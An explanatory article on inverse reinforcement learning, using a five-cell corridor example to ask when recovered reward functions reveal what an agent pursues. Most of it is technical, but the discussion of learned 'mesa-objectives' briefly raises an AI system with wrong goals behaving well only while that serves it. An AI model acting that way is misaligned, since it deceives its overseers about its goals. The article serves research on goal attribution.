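# When do recovered reward functions genuinely explain what an agent is pursuing?

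## What is a recovered reward function, and what would it have to explain?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods take a record of an agent's behaviour and return a reward function. This function gives a number to each situation or step, high for what the agent apparently seeks and low for what it apparently avoids. The agent may be a taxi driver, an animal, a robot or a language model. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form and named two uses for it: teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

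The result has to meet a different standard in each of these uses. A robot that learned to drive from a demonstrator succeeds if it drives well, but a researcher's claim that an animal or an AI system is pursuing a certain goal can be false even when the reward function behind it fits every recorded action. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is still no established method for attributing goals to agents reliably, and they count IRL as a direct attempt at one.

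### States, actions and a corridor

IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The world is a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads, perhaps with some randomness, to the next state. The states, actions and transitions between states, together with a reward function, a starting state and a discount factor, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, and it gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

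A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to the step from state s to state s′ by action a. To compare policies, we add up these rewards over time, usually multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This discounted total is the return. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it picks only actions that lead to the highest expected return.

Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a coin that stays in cell 5. The agent has two actions, left and right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. Wherever it starts, it walks right. Once in cell 5 it keeps pressing against the end wall, and so it stays there. Here are three goals it might have:

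- The coin: reward 1 for every step that ends in the cell with the coin, otherwise 0.
- Cell 5: reward 1 for every step that ends in cell 5, otherwise 0.
- Moving right: reward 1 for every choice of the action "right", whether or not a wall blocks it.

With γ = 0.9 and a start in cell 1, the coin reward is 0 for three steps and then 1 on every step, for a return of 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29. Stepping into the left wall first would reduce that to 6.56, and a step left from any other cell also lowers the return. The cell 5 reward gives identical numbers because the coin is in cell 5. Under the reward for moving right, the agent receives 1 on every step, for a return of 10, and starting with a step left would reduce that to 9. Walking right is therefore the only optimal policy under each of the three rewards, so watching the agent longer in this corridor can't distinguish between them.

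### Inferring the reward from the behaviour

The calculation above derives behaviour from reward. IRL infers reward from behaviour, so it needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's reward turns into action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most algorithms use one of three. The simplest is perfect optimality. Under Boltzmann rationality, a form of noisy optimality, the agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the best return still available after that action and a higher β means the agent errs less often. Under causal entropy maximisation, the agent gives up some return to keep its choices random.

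Suppose the corridor agent is after the coin and is Boltzmann-rational. It should step right from cell 1 about 67 per cent of the time if β = 1, and about 99.9 per cent of the time if β = 10. So whether a step left counts as evidence that the agent isn't after the coin depends on β, which the analyst may have fixed in advance.

Even with the behavioural model fixed, infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). The main forms of IRL are different ways of choosing among them.

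Maximum margin methods, which go back to Ng and Russell, choose the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This works well when the demonstrator is clearly better than the alternatives, but less well for real demonstrations, because they are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and because people care about things the analyst forgot to include.

Maximum entropy methods start from a list of features, such as distance driven or turns taken. They find the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's average totals on those features, which avoids adding assumptions the data do not require. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights that produce this policy also make the recorded actions most likely.

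Bayesian IRL gives each reward function a prior probability, updates on the recorded actions, and returns a distribution over rewards. This seems more informative for goal attribution because it shows how much doubt remains. It also shows that the older maximum margin approach assumes a prior. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the original maximum margin answer is the single most probable reward under a prior that favours sparse rewards, those that are zero almost everywhere. If the method recovers a map with only one rewarded square, some of that sparsity may come from the prior.

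### Training reward, reward model, recovered reward, pursued goal

Writers on this subject use "the reward" for several things that can come apart.

The training reward is the signal engineers used to train the agent. In the corridor, it might have been a point for getting the coin. A taxi driver has no training reward in this sense.

A reward model is a network that developers train, usually on human judgements, to output a reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed building agents this way for tasks where nobody can write the reward down. Language models are the familiar example. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a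 word. The reward is the only missing part, so developers have to construct it from data. The reward model's output then serves as the training reward, but the model is also an attempt to capture what people want, and that attempt can fail. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a system that learns about driving from a human. A dashboard light comes on whenever the human brakes, and the system learns to reward braking when the light is on, even though the light isn't the reason the human brakes.

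The recovered reward is the reward function an inference method returns after observing the finished agent. Leike and colleagues describe it as the reward the agent "seems" to be optimising, and call the difference between it and the reward model the reward-result gap. The gap can open even when the reward model is correct, for instance because the agent explored too little or its training stalled. This is in tension with the same paper's claim that whoever understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. That claim is safe only where training has made the agent optimise that function, which cannot be assumed.

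The pursued goal is whatever outcome, if any, the agent's own decision process steers towards. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use a narrower term, "mesa-objective", for the criterion that a trained system actively uses when it searches among possible outputs. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which they define as the objective that perfect IRL would recover. Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nothing in those mazes distinguishes the two. Similarly, an agent trained to reach the coin may have learned only to go right.

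A behavioural objective always exists, which makes it a weak explanation of what an agent is pursuing. As Hubinger and colleagues note, even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, though it pursues nothing (how to tell whether a system has a goal at all is a separate problem). "Moving right" in the corridor is the same kind of objective, because it rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does.

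### What "the agent pursues R" may mean

At its weakest, the sentence means that R summarises the observed behaviour, in that an agent maximising R under the chosen behavioural model would have acted as this one did. Such a fit is easy to achieve. Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it reproduces the behaviour perfectly under the maximum entropy model. But that reward only restates the policy. A summary is worth having when it is much shorter than the policy, or when it also fits behaviour that the analyst held back. In an early study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, for example, a maximum entropy model correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in a held-out sample, though these were still taxi routes in the same city.

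A stronger reading is that R predicts what the agent will do when conditions change. Economists have long wanted this from estimated preferences. Denmark's tax on new cars has been among the highest in the world and has varied too little to extrapolate from, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated their behaviour under others. This works only if preferences stay fixed when conditions change, and recovered rewards often fail to meet that condition. Rawat and Rust recount an experiment in which two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" were disabled. An agent trained by an imitation method whose implied reward depended on the original dynamics failed completely. An agent given a reward from a method designed to separate reward from dynamics developed a new crawling gait.

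One modified corridor is enough to distinguish the candidates. It is extended to seven cells, with the coin moved to cell 1 and the agent starting in cell 3. An agent seeking the coin turns left. An agent seeking cell 5 walks right to it, then steps off and back because it has no action for standing still. An agent that just moves right continues to cell 7.

Attributing a goal to an agent can help predict its behaviour even if the goal exists nowhere in the agent's head. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps an observer predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whether or not they hold that belief. The paper also proves that even when an agent is competent and the observer can measure its utility, past behaviour generally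 only narrows down what the agent will do in a new environment, because that behaviour is consistent with different beliefs about how the world works.

The strongest reading is that something inside the agent represents R, or the outcome R rewards, and causes the behaviour. In the corridor agent, this might be an internal record of the coin's location, and altering that record would change where the agent walks. An agent that merely moves right would need no such record. Safety researchers care about this reading because a system with the wrong goals may behave well while good behaviour is useful to it. Arghal and colleagues cite this possibility as one reason to examine a language model's internal activations as well as its moves.

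The three readings do not form a strict hierarchy, because R can be right about what causes an agent's behavior and still, on its own, predict that behavior poorly. For example, an agent may be pursuing the coin but fail to reach it because it is incompetent or wrong about where the coin is. Predicting behavior from a causal claim also requires some account of what the agent believes and can do.

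Imitation needs only the summary. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can come close to an expert's performance, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, without recovering that reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R = w·φ. Then the expected return of a policy is w·μ, where μ is the vector of expected discounted feature totals under that policy. If the learner's μ equals the expert's, their returns are equal for every w, so the learner doesn't need to know the true w. A robot that copies the corridor agent scores just as well whether the original was after the coin, the cell or the direction. But someone who wants to know why the agent walks right has to find out which of the three it was after. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction, arguing that the inferred preferences must match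 the demonstrator's real ones when the purpose is to understand the agent, but not when it is to imitate it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausible and faithful interpretations of language-processing systems. An interpretation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to conflate the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case.

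An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides. They want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement for this reason, and because people who could recognise the right explanation by looking would not need one. They also argue that every explanation simplifies, so faithfulness is a matter of degree and the sensible aim is an explanation faithful enough for its purpose. Four years later, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) still found that work on language models' explanations put too much weight on plausibility.

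A recovered reward function has to be faithful only when it is read causally, as a claim about the agent's reasoning. If someone offers it purely as a summary, it can't be wrong about that reasoning. But readers can mistake a summary for a causal claim, and pictures encourage this. Suppose an analyst draws the corridor agent's recovered reward as a heat map over the five cells, and cell 5 is highlighted. Most people will see that the coin is there and conclude that the agent wants it. The map would look the same for an agent that seeks cell 5, and it can't show a reward for moving right at all, because that reward attaches to an action and not to a place. A method that receives only the agent's steps in this corridor has to return the same map for all three agents, so the conclusion that the agent wants the coin is wrong for two of them.

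## How many different reward functions fit the same behaviour?

Many more rewards fit the agent's behaviour than the three goals in the corridor, even if the analyst knows exactly how the agent turns reward into action and can watch it indefinitely. Researchers have worked out exactly which rewards fit, and the set depends on whether the agent makes mistakes and on how many environments the analyst sees it in. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, but some would put a bright spot on the map where the agent has no goal.

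### The reward that fits everything

If every step earns the same amount, no policy is better than any other, so all of them are optimal. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour at all. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and they described the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

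(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the return from each state if the agent follows π. So the condition is that taking action a instead of the policy's choice, in any state, never raises the average return from the next state. R = 0 always satisfies this condition, as does any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies it and the sum of any two such rewards.

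If rewards can depend on actions, another easy solution is to give any positive reward to whatever action the agent takes in each state and zero to the rest, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. In the corridor, this is the reward for moving right.

### Potential shaping

A less obvious family of solutions comes from engineering practice. Engineers often add bonuses to a reward so that an agent learns faster, and they need to know which bonuses leave the best behaviour unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind that always does. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, its potential, to each state, and change the reward to

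R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent now collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. Because γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero, so the new return is the old return minus Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so it loses Φ(s₀) whatever it does. The same argument works from any later state, which gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for every action a. The values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, so the best action stays best. The gaps between the values also stay the same, so a Boltzmann-rational agent makes the same mistakes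 as often as before.

Take the coin reward with γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. A step into cell 3 now adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, and a step out of it subtracts 10. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted, and a visit adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 overall. The agent still does best to walk from cell 1 to the coin, and its return is still 0.729. But a map that colours each cell by the reward for arriving from the left now shows 0, 9, −10 and 1 for cells 2 to 5, so the brightest cell is cell 3, which the agent only passes through.

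The penalty for leaving cell 3 is essential. Without it, an agent in cell 2 that gets a bonus of 9 for entering cell 3 would do best to step in and out forever. Its return would be about 47, compared with about 17 for walking on to the coin. Klassen (2016) recalls a real case in lecture slides on the 1999 paper. Researchers rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for moving towards its goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

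Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling may alter the optimal policy unless we know more about the environment. An IRL analyst usually knows more, because the recorded behaviour comes from one particular environment, so many more rewards can fit that behaviour.

### What an optimal policy leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly the reward functions that have the same optimal actions as the original. Each state s can be given any value Ψ(s). The rewards must then be set so that, for each originally optimal action, the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state equals Ψ(s). For every other action, this sum must fall short of Ψ(s), by any amount.

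If Ψ is 10 everywhere in the corridor, a step right must earn 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 and a step left must earn less than 1. The reward for moving right meets these conditions, and so does a reward that penalises each step left by a million points. Both fit because an optimal policy shows which action is best in each state, but not by how much.

It also doesn't show how the agent would rank suboptimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some rewards share their optimal policies but order the other policies differently. For example, two bad policies in the corridor both start from cell 1. The first walks right but always turns back at cell 4, and the second picks left or right at random. The first is better under the reward for moving right, with a return of 6.16 against 5, but the second is better under the coin reward because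 it sometimes reaches the coin and the first never does.

All this assumes that the analyst knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states it never enters, and that the agent uses every optimal action when several tie. If it always breaks ties the same way, its behaviour doesn't determine the set of optimal policies. Analysts also normally have only recorded paths. Suppose the corridor agent always starts in cell 3. It walks right, so nobody sees what it would do in cells 1 and 2. It might also value cell 1, at 0.99 for every step that ends there, and we would never find out, because cell 1 is as far away as the coin and worth slightly less. A value above 1 would make the agent walk left instead. Skalse and colleagues show that, in general, the rewards in unvisited states can take any values that wouldn't have led the agent to go there.

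### What mistakes add

We can learn more about an agent's reward function if the agent makes errors and we know how those errors depend on reward. A constant reward no longer fits all behaviour, because a noisily optimal agent would choose at random under it. The scale of the reward also affects how often the agent errs. If β = 1, an agent seeking the coin steps left from cell 4 about 13 per cent of the time, and doubling the reward would cut that to about 2 per cent.

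Goals that share an optimal policy can still lead an agent to make different mistakes, which can help us tell the goals apart. The table shows the predicted share of left steps under each of our three goals for a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Cell | Coin, or cell 5 | Moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 27% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 15% | 27% |
| 4 | 13% | 27% |
| 5 | 27% | 27% |

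An agent pursuing the coin loses more by turning back in the cells just before it, so it should make that mistake less often there. An agent that likes moving right loses the same amount wherever it turns back. With enough data from the original corridor, we can therefore distinguish a reward for moving right from a reward for the coin or for cell 5, but we still can't tell those last two apart.

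Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy of a noisily optimal agent, whether Boltzmann-rational or maximising causal entropy, determines its reward up to exactly two kinds of change, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the floor is slippery and a step right from cell 4 succeeds nine times in ten. Then a reward of 1 for landing in cell 5 has the same average as a reward of 0.9 for the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The rewards of transitions that can never happen can also take any value. Observing only the agent's paths adds little ambiguity, because a noisy agent eventually tries every action and only unreachable transitions stay hidden.

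Cao and colleagues get to a similar result by a different route, for rewards that depend on the state and action only. Their agent maximises return plus λ times the randomness of its choices. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v we like, they show that the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces that policy, with v as the agent's value function. No other rewards do. A count of the unknowns makes the result plausible. In the corridor, five cells and two actions need ten reward numbers. The policy supplies five, one probability per cell, since the two probabilities in a cell add up to 1. The other five are the values v(1) to v(5), and the behaviour tells us nothing direct about them. Setting v to zero and λ to 1 gives the reward that only restates the policy, the log-probability reward that Rawat and Rust describe. Cao and colleagues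 note that many maximum entropy methods in effect take v to be constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent doesn't look ahead.

To draw a single map, the analyst has to fix v. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the recovered reward is defined only after such a choice. One common convention is to pick one action and set its reward to zero in every state. In the corridor, setting "left" to zero recovers the coin reward as we wrote it, with 1 for pressing right in cells 4 and 5 and nothing elsewhere. Setting "right" to zero instead gives a reward that is never positive and penalises pressing left by 0.73, 1.54, 1.71, 1.9 and 1 in cells 1 to 5. Both rewards fit the same behaviour, but the first suggests that the agent wants what is in cell 5, and the second suggests that it dislikes going left.

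### When the leftover ambiguity matters

The ambiguity left by a noisily optimal policy doesn't matter if the analyst only wants to predict or reproduce behaviour in the same environment. Skalse and Abate show that all the reward functions that fit the policy rank every policy in the same order in that environment, but this is not guaranteed once the environment changes.

Shaping cancels only for the discount factor used to construct it. The shaped coin reward gives 9 for entering cell 3 and subtracts 10 for leaving, so an agent trained on it with γ = 0.5 gets 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 from each visit. Cell 3, which was a false goal on the map, becomes a real goal for this agent. The agent will move in and out of cell 3 forever, and would even leave the coin to do so, whereas an agent with the original coin reward would stay at the coin.

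Even a small change in γ can change the optimal policy, because Φ can be arbitrarily large. With Φ = 1,000 in cell 3, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 leaves a net reward of 900 − 890 = 10 on each visit, enough to outweigh the coin. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that data from one discount factor can't guarantee the right optimal policy under another, unless the agent's actions make no difference to where it goes.

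Skalse and colleagues prove the same for changes in how actions lead to states. Here the result follows from S′-redistribution. We can't tell from behaviour on the slippery floor whether the agent values arriving in cell 5 or trying to get there. On a floor where steps from cell 4 mostly fail, the two are no longer equivalent. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, this argument needs rewards that depend on where the agent lands. Whether we allow such rewards therefore determines how much we can learn from a second environment.

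### Several environments, several agents

Cao and colleagues' formula suggests a way to resolve this ambiguity. Suppose we observe two agents that have the same reward but act in different environments or discount the future differently. Each agent's policy gives a formula for f with its own unknown values, and the two formulas must agree. In the corridor, this gives ten equations (one for each cell and action) in ten unknowns (five values for each agent). If the environments differ enough, the equations have only one solution apart from an added constant, which never affects behaviour. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this condition on the environments requires that no non-trivial pair of shaping potentials, one for each environment, changes the reward in the same way in both.

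Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check in practice. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with an equivalent test on a matrix built from the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors. The two agents fix the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix (the number of independent equations it contains) is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is one less than 2|S| because the constant remains undetermined. For the corridor, the rank must be 9.

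If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. It takes the difference between two actions' transition probabilities in each state and checks whether the resulting matrix has rank |S| − 1. The five-cell corridor passes with rank 4, because left and right are equally good in every cell only if all the cells have the same value. A patient and an impatient agent in that corridor would therefore be enough to recover a reward they share. Both give the same weight to immediate reward but different weights to later reward, so comparing their behaviour separates the two kinds of reward.

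This is a strong result, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. The two agents must have the same reward, and an analyst trying to find out what agents want may have no grounds for assuming that. Observing one agent in two environments avoids this problem only if the agent's goal is the same in both.

The reward must also depend only on the state and action, not on the next state. Shaping in its original form adds reward for entering a state and subtracts it for leaving, which preserves the optimal policy under any transition probabilities as long as γ stays the same. If we allow rewards of that form, no rearrangement of the corridor can rule out the bright spot in cell 3. Otherwise, the extra 9 belongs to pressing right in cell 2, whatever happens next. If there were a wall between cells 2 and 3, an agent with that reward would keep pushing against it, getting 9 points each time. If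 the agent we observe doesn't do this, we can discard the bright spot.

The answer also depends on what counts as a state. So far we have described the corridor by the agent's cell alone. In that description "the coin" and "cell 5" are the same function, so even if a theorem lets us recover that function exactly, the analyst still has to decide what to call it. To separate them, the state has to record where the coin is. But Rolland and colleagues also show that no number of experts can identify the reward if the state includes a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather or customer demand. The coin's position is such a variable if the agent can't move the coin. An agent might like the coin to be in cell 5 regardless of where the agent is, and this preference would never affect its actions. Missing it doesn't affect predictions of what the agent will do, but it does mean that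 behaviour can't give a complete list of what an agent values.

A deadline can help distinguish between reward functions, as a second environment can. On the last step, an agent's choice reflects only the immediate reward and the value of the final state. A noisy agent that wants the coin then has no reason to prefer either direction from cell 2, since the coin is out of reach. With β = 1, an agent that likes moving right still goes right 73 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that a known deadline and final reward can determine the whole reward up to a constant, if the reward stays the same over time, the agent can reach every state, and its actions have varied enough effects.

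Analysts can also narrow the set of possible rewards by making assumptions. Rolland and colleagues show that restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few chosen features makes the reward easier to identify and interpret. If we assume that the reward doesn't depend on the action, a single noisy agent is enough in any environment that passes the test for two discount factors, including the corridor. But this assumption rules out a reward for moving right before we have looked at any data. The theorem holds only if a reward of the assumed kind exists.

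Data from other agents can help with the states that one agent never visits. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool data from agents with different rewards in one environment. They assume that the rewards combine a small number of shared components, so an agent needn't visit every state if others visit the ones it misses. This fills in missing observations, but any conclusion about an agent's preferences in a state it never visited comes from that assumption and from other agents' behaviour.

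Even where the reward is identifiable in theory, it can be difficult to estimate. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues add that the rank test can mislead when the transition probabilities are estimates, because a tiny error can change the rank. They also show that full identification isn't always necessary, because under a weaker condition any reward that fits two experts can be used to train an optimal agent for a third environment.

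### An observer who chooses the tests

So far the observer has had to use whatever environments were available, but Amin and Singh let the observer choose them. They divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability covers differences between rewards that no environment could reveal. For rewards that depend only on the state, the only such differences are an added constant and a positive scale factor. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment, so Amin and Singh treat them as the same reward. Experimental unidentifiability covers the differences that observing the agent in another environment could reveal.

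Their example is a grid in which the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and pass through it when that doesn't lengthen the path. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one arrangement, the agent's behaviour reveals that y is worth something. In another, the agent goes to y because x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows the relative size of the two rewards as well as which is larger.

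An observer who can build any environment needs very few of them. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the candidates each time. Then, in each remaining state, it lets the agent either stay there or take a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent shows how much that state is worth. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because each environment can test many states at once.

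None of this rules out a constant reward. An agent with a constant reward may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a goal. Amin and Singh define the problem so that the method may return anything when the true reward is constant. That is reasonable if we already know the agent has a goal, but it means the experiments can't establish that it has one.

Real observers can't build any environment they like, so Amin and Singh also tested a restricted version in which the observer could only place walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried over a thousand combinations of a single maze and a setting for the standard method, and even the best got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5. When the observer can run repeated trials, they propose choosing the maze expected to rule out the most remaining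 reward functions before each trial, and they prove that this needs only slightly more trials than the best possible strategy.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar for noisily optimal experts and a fixed list of environments. Their method goes through the whole list until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment where another demonstration would be most informative. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations the alternatives needed. But if a difference between two rewards doesn't affect behaviour in any environment on the list, more demonstrations won't reveal it, and predictions for other environments may have a permanent error.

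The choice of tests matters even in the corridor. The seven-cell version, with the coin moved to cell 1, separates our three candidate goals. However, it changes both the corridor's length and the coin's position, so a fourth candidate can produce the same behaviour as seeking the coin. Suppose the agent ignores the coin, and gets 1 for every step that ends in cell 5 and 0.6 for every step that ends in cell 1. In the original corridor it always walks right, because staying in cell 1 forever is worth 6 and going from there to cell 5 is worth 7.29. In the longer corridor, cell 5 is no longer next to the end wall, so the agent can't stay there and collects its reward only on every other step. Starting from cell 3, going to cell 5 is worth about 4.7 and going to cell 1 is worth 5.4, so the agent turns left, just as one seeking the coin would.

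It is better to change one thing at a time. We first keep the corridor at five cells and move only the coin, to cell 1. Any agent whose reward depends only on cells and actions faces the same problem as before, so it keeps walking right. If the agent turns left, the coin's position matters to it. If it still walks right, we open the end wall to add cells 6 and 7, which distinguishes a reward for cell 5 from a reward for moving right, as the seven-cell version did. Neither change would show whether an agent that followed the coin was pursuing the coin itself or anything shiny. To find out, we would have to put another shiny object in the corridor.

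## Can behaviour reveal goals when the agent's reasoning and beliefs are unknown?

So far, we have assumed that the analyst knows the correct behavioural model. The corridor agent was either optimal or Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and it knew the corridor's layout. Analysts rarely know this much in practice. People plan badly in systematic ways, and nobody writes a trained neural network's decision procedure by hand. Without a behavioural model, the analyst can't rule out any reward, even by watching the agent in more corridors.

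### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a pair (p, R). The reward R is what the agent wants, and the planner p is the procedure that turns a reward into a policy, including all of the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair fits the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst knows the environment and all of π, but not p or R, so further observation can't add anything.

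At least three kinds of pair fit the corridor agent that always walks right:

- The planner picks the actions with the highest return, and the reward is 1 for every step that ends in the coin's cell.
- The planner picks the actions with the lowest return, and the reward is −1 for every step that ends in the coin's cell. Walking right collects the most −1s, so this planner walks right too.
- The planner outputs "right" in every cell and ignores the reward. The reward could then be anything, including 1 for every step that ends in cell 1, at the opposite end from the coin.

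For any policy and any reward, the third construction gives a planner that produces that policy from that reward, which proves the no-free-lunch result. The policy therefore places no restriction on the reward without assumptions about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

A robot acting on the agent's behalf can do badly if it guesses the agent's reward wrongly. Suppose each step's reward is between −1 and 1. Whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward that fits the agent's behaviour is at least half the largest possible loss. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the largest possible loss is 20, from collecting −1 forever instead of 1, so the robot can never rule out a loss of 10.

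Amin and Singh's method of choosing new environments doesn't solve this problem. If we move the coin to cell 1 and the agent turns left, the maximiser and the minimiser both fit as well as before. The planner that ignores reward also fits if we describe it as always walking towards the coin.

How much this matters depends on what we want to know. Engineers often describe a task as minimising a cost function, and an agent described that way still steers towards the same outcome. Describing the agent as a minimiser therefore doesn't imply that it pursues a different goal. However, a robot that tried to help by raising the "reward" the agent is said to minimise would keep it away from the coin.

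The distinction between an agent's goals and its planning matters more when the agent seems to fail. Suppose another agent walks to the right but always turns back at cell 4. It may plan perfectly and want to be in cell 4, or it may want the coin and misjudge the last step every time. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise object to the economic practice of inferring preferences from choices, because missing an achievable goal doesn't show that a person wanted to miss it.

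### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Adding one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, turns a program for any planner-reward pair that fits the policy into a program for the policy itself. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. A few instructions also turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair is a planner that ignores reward, with a reward of zero. Another is a greedy planner, which looks only at the next step's reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. In the corridor, that is the reward for moving right. These degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest. Reversing the signs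 of both the planner and the reward also adds very little complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would accept is more complex than these, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people's preferences has to state how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone doesn't answer such questions, and people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. The claim that the accepted pair is more complex is a conjecture, but they prove the earlier results, assuming a programming language in which the basic operations are short.

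The result is weaker than it may sound. Suppose an agent finds the coin in a million different mazes. The shortest program for its policy probably contains a search for the coin. The degenerate pair puts that whole program into the planner and sets the reward to zero, so the search is still there, as part of the planner. Choosing the simplest program may well lead us to one that seeks the coin, even though simplicity doesn't determine which part of it to call the reward.

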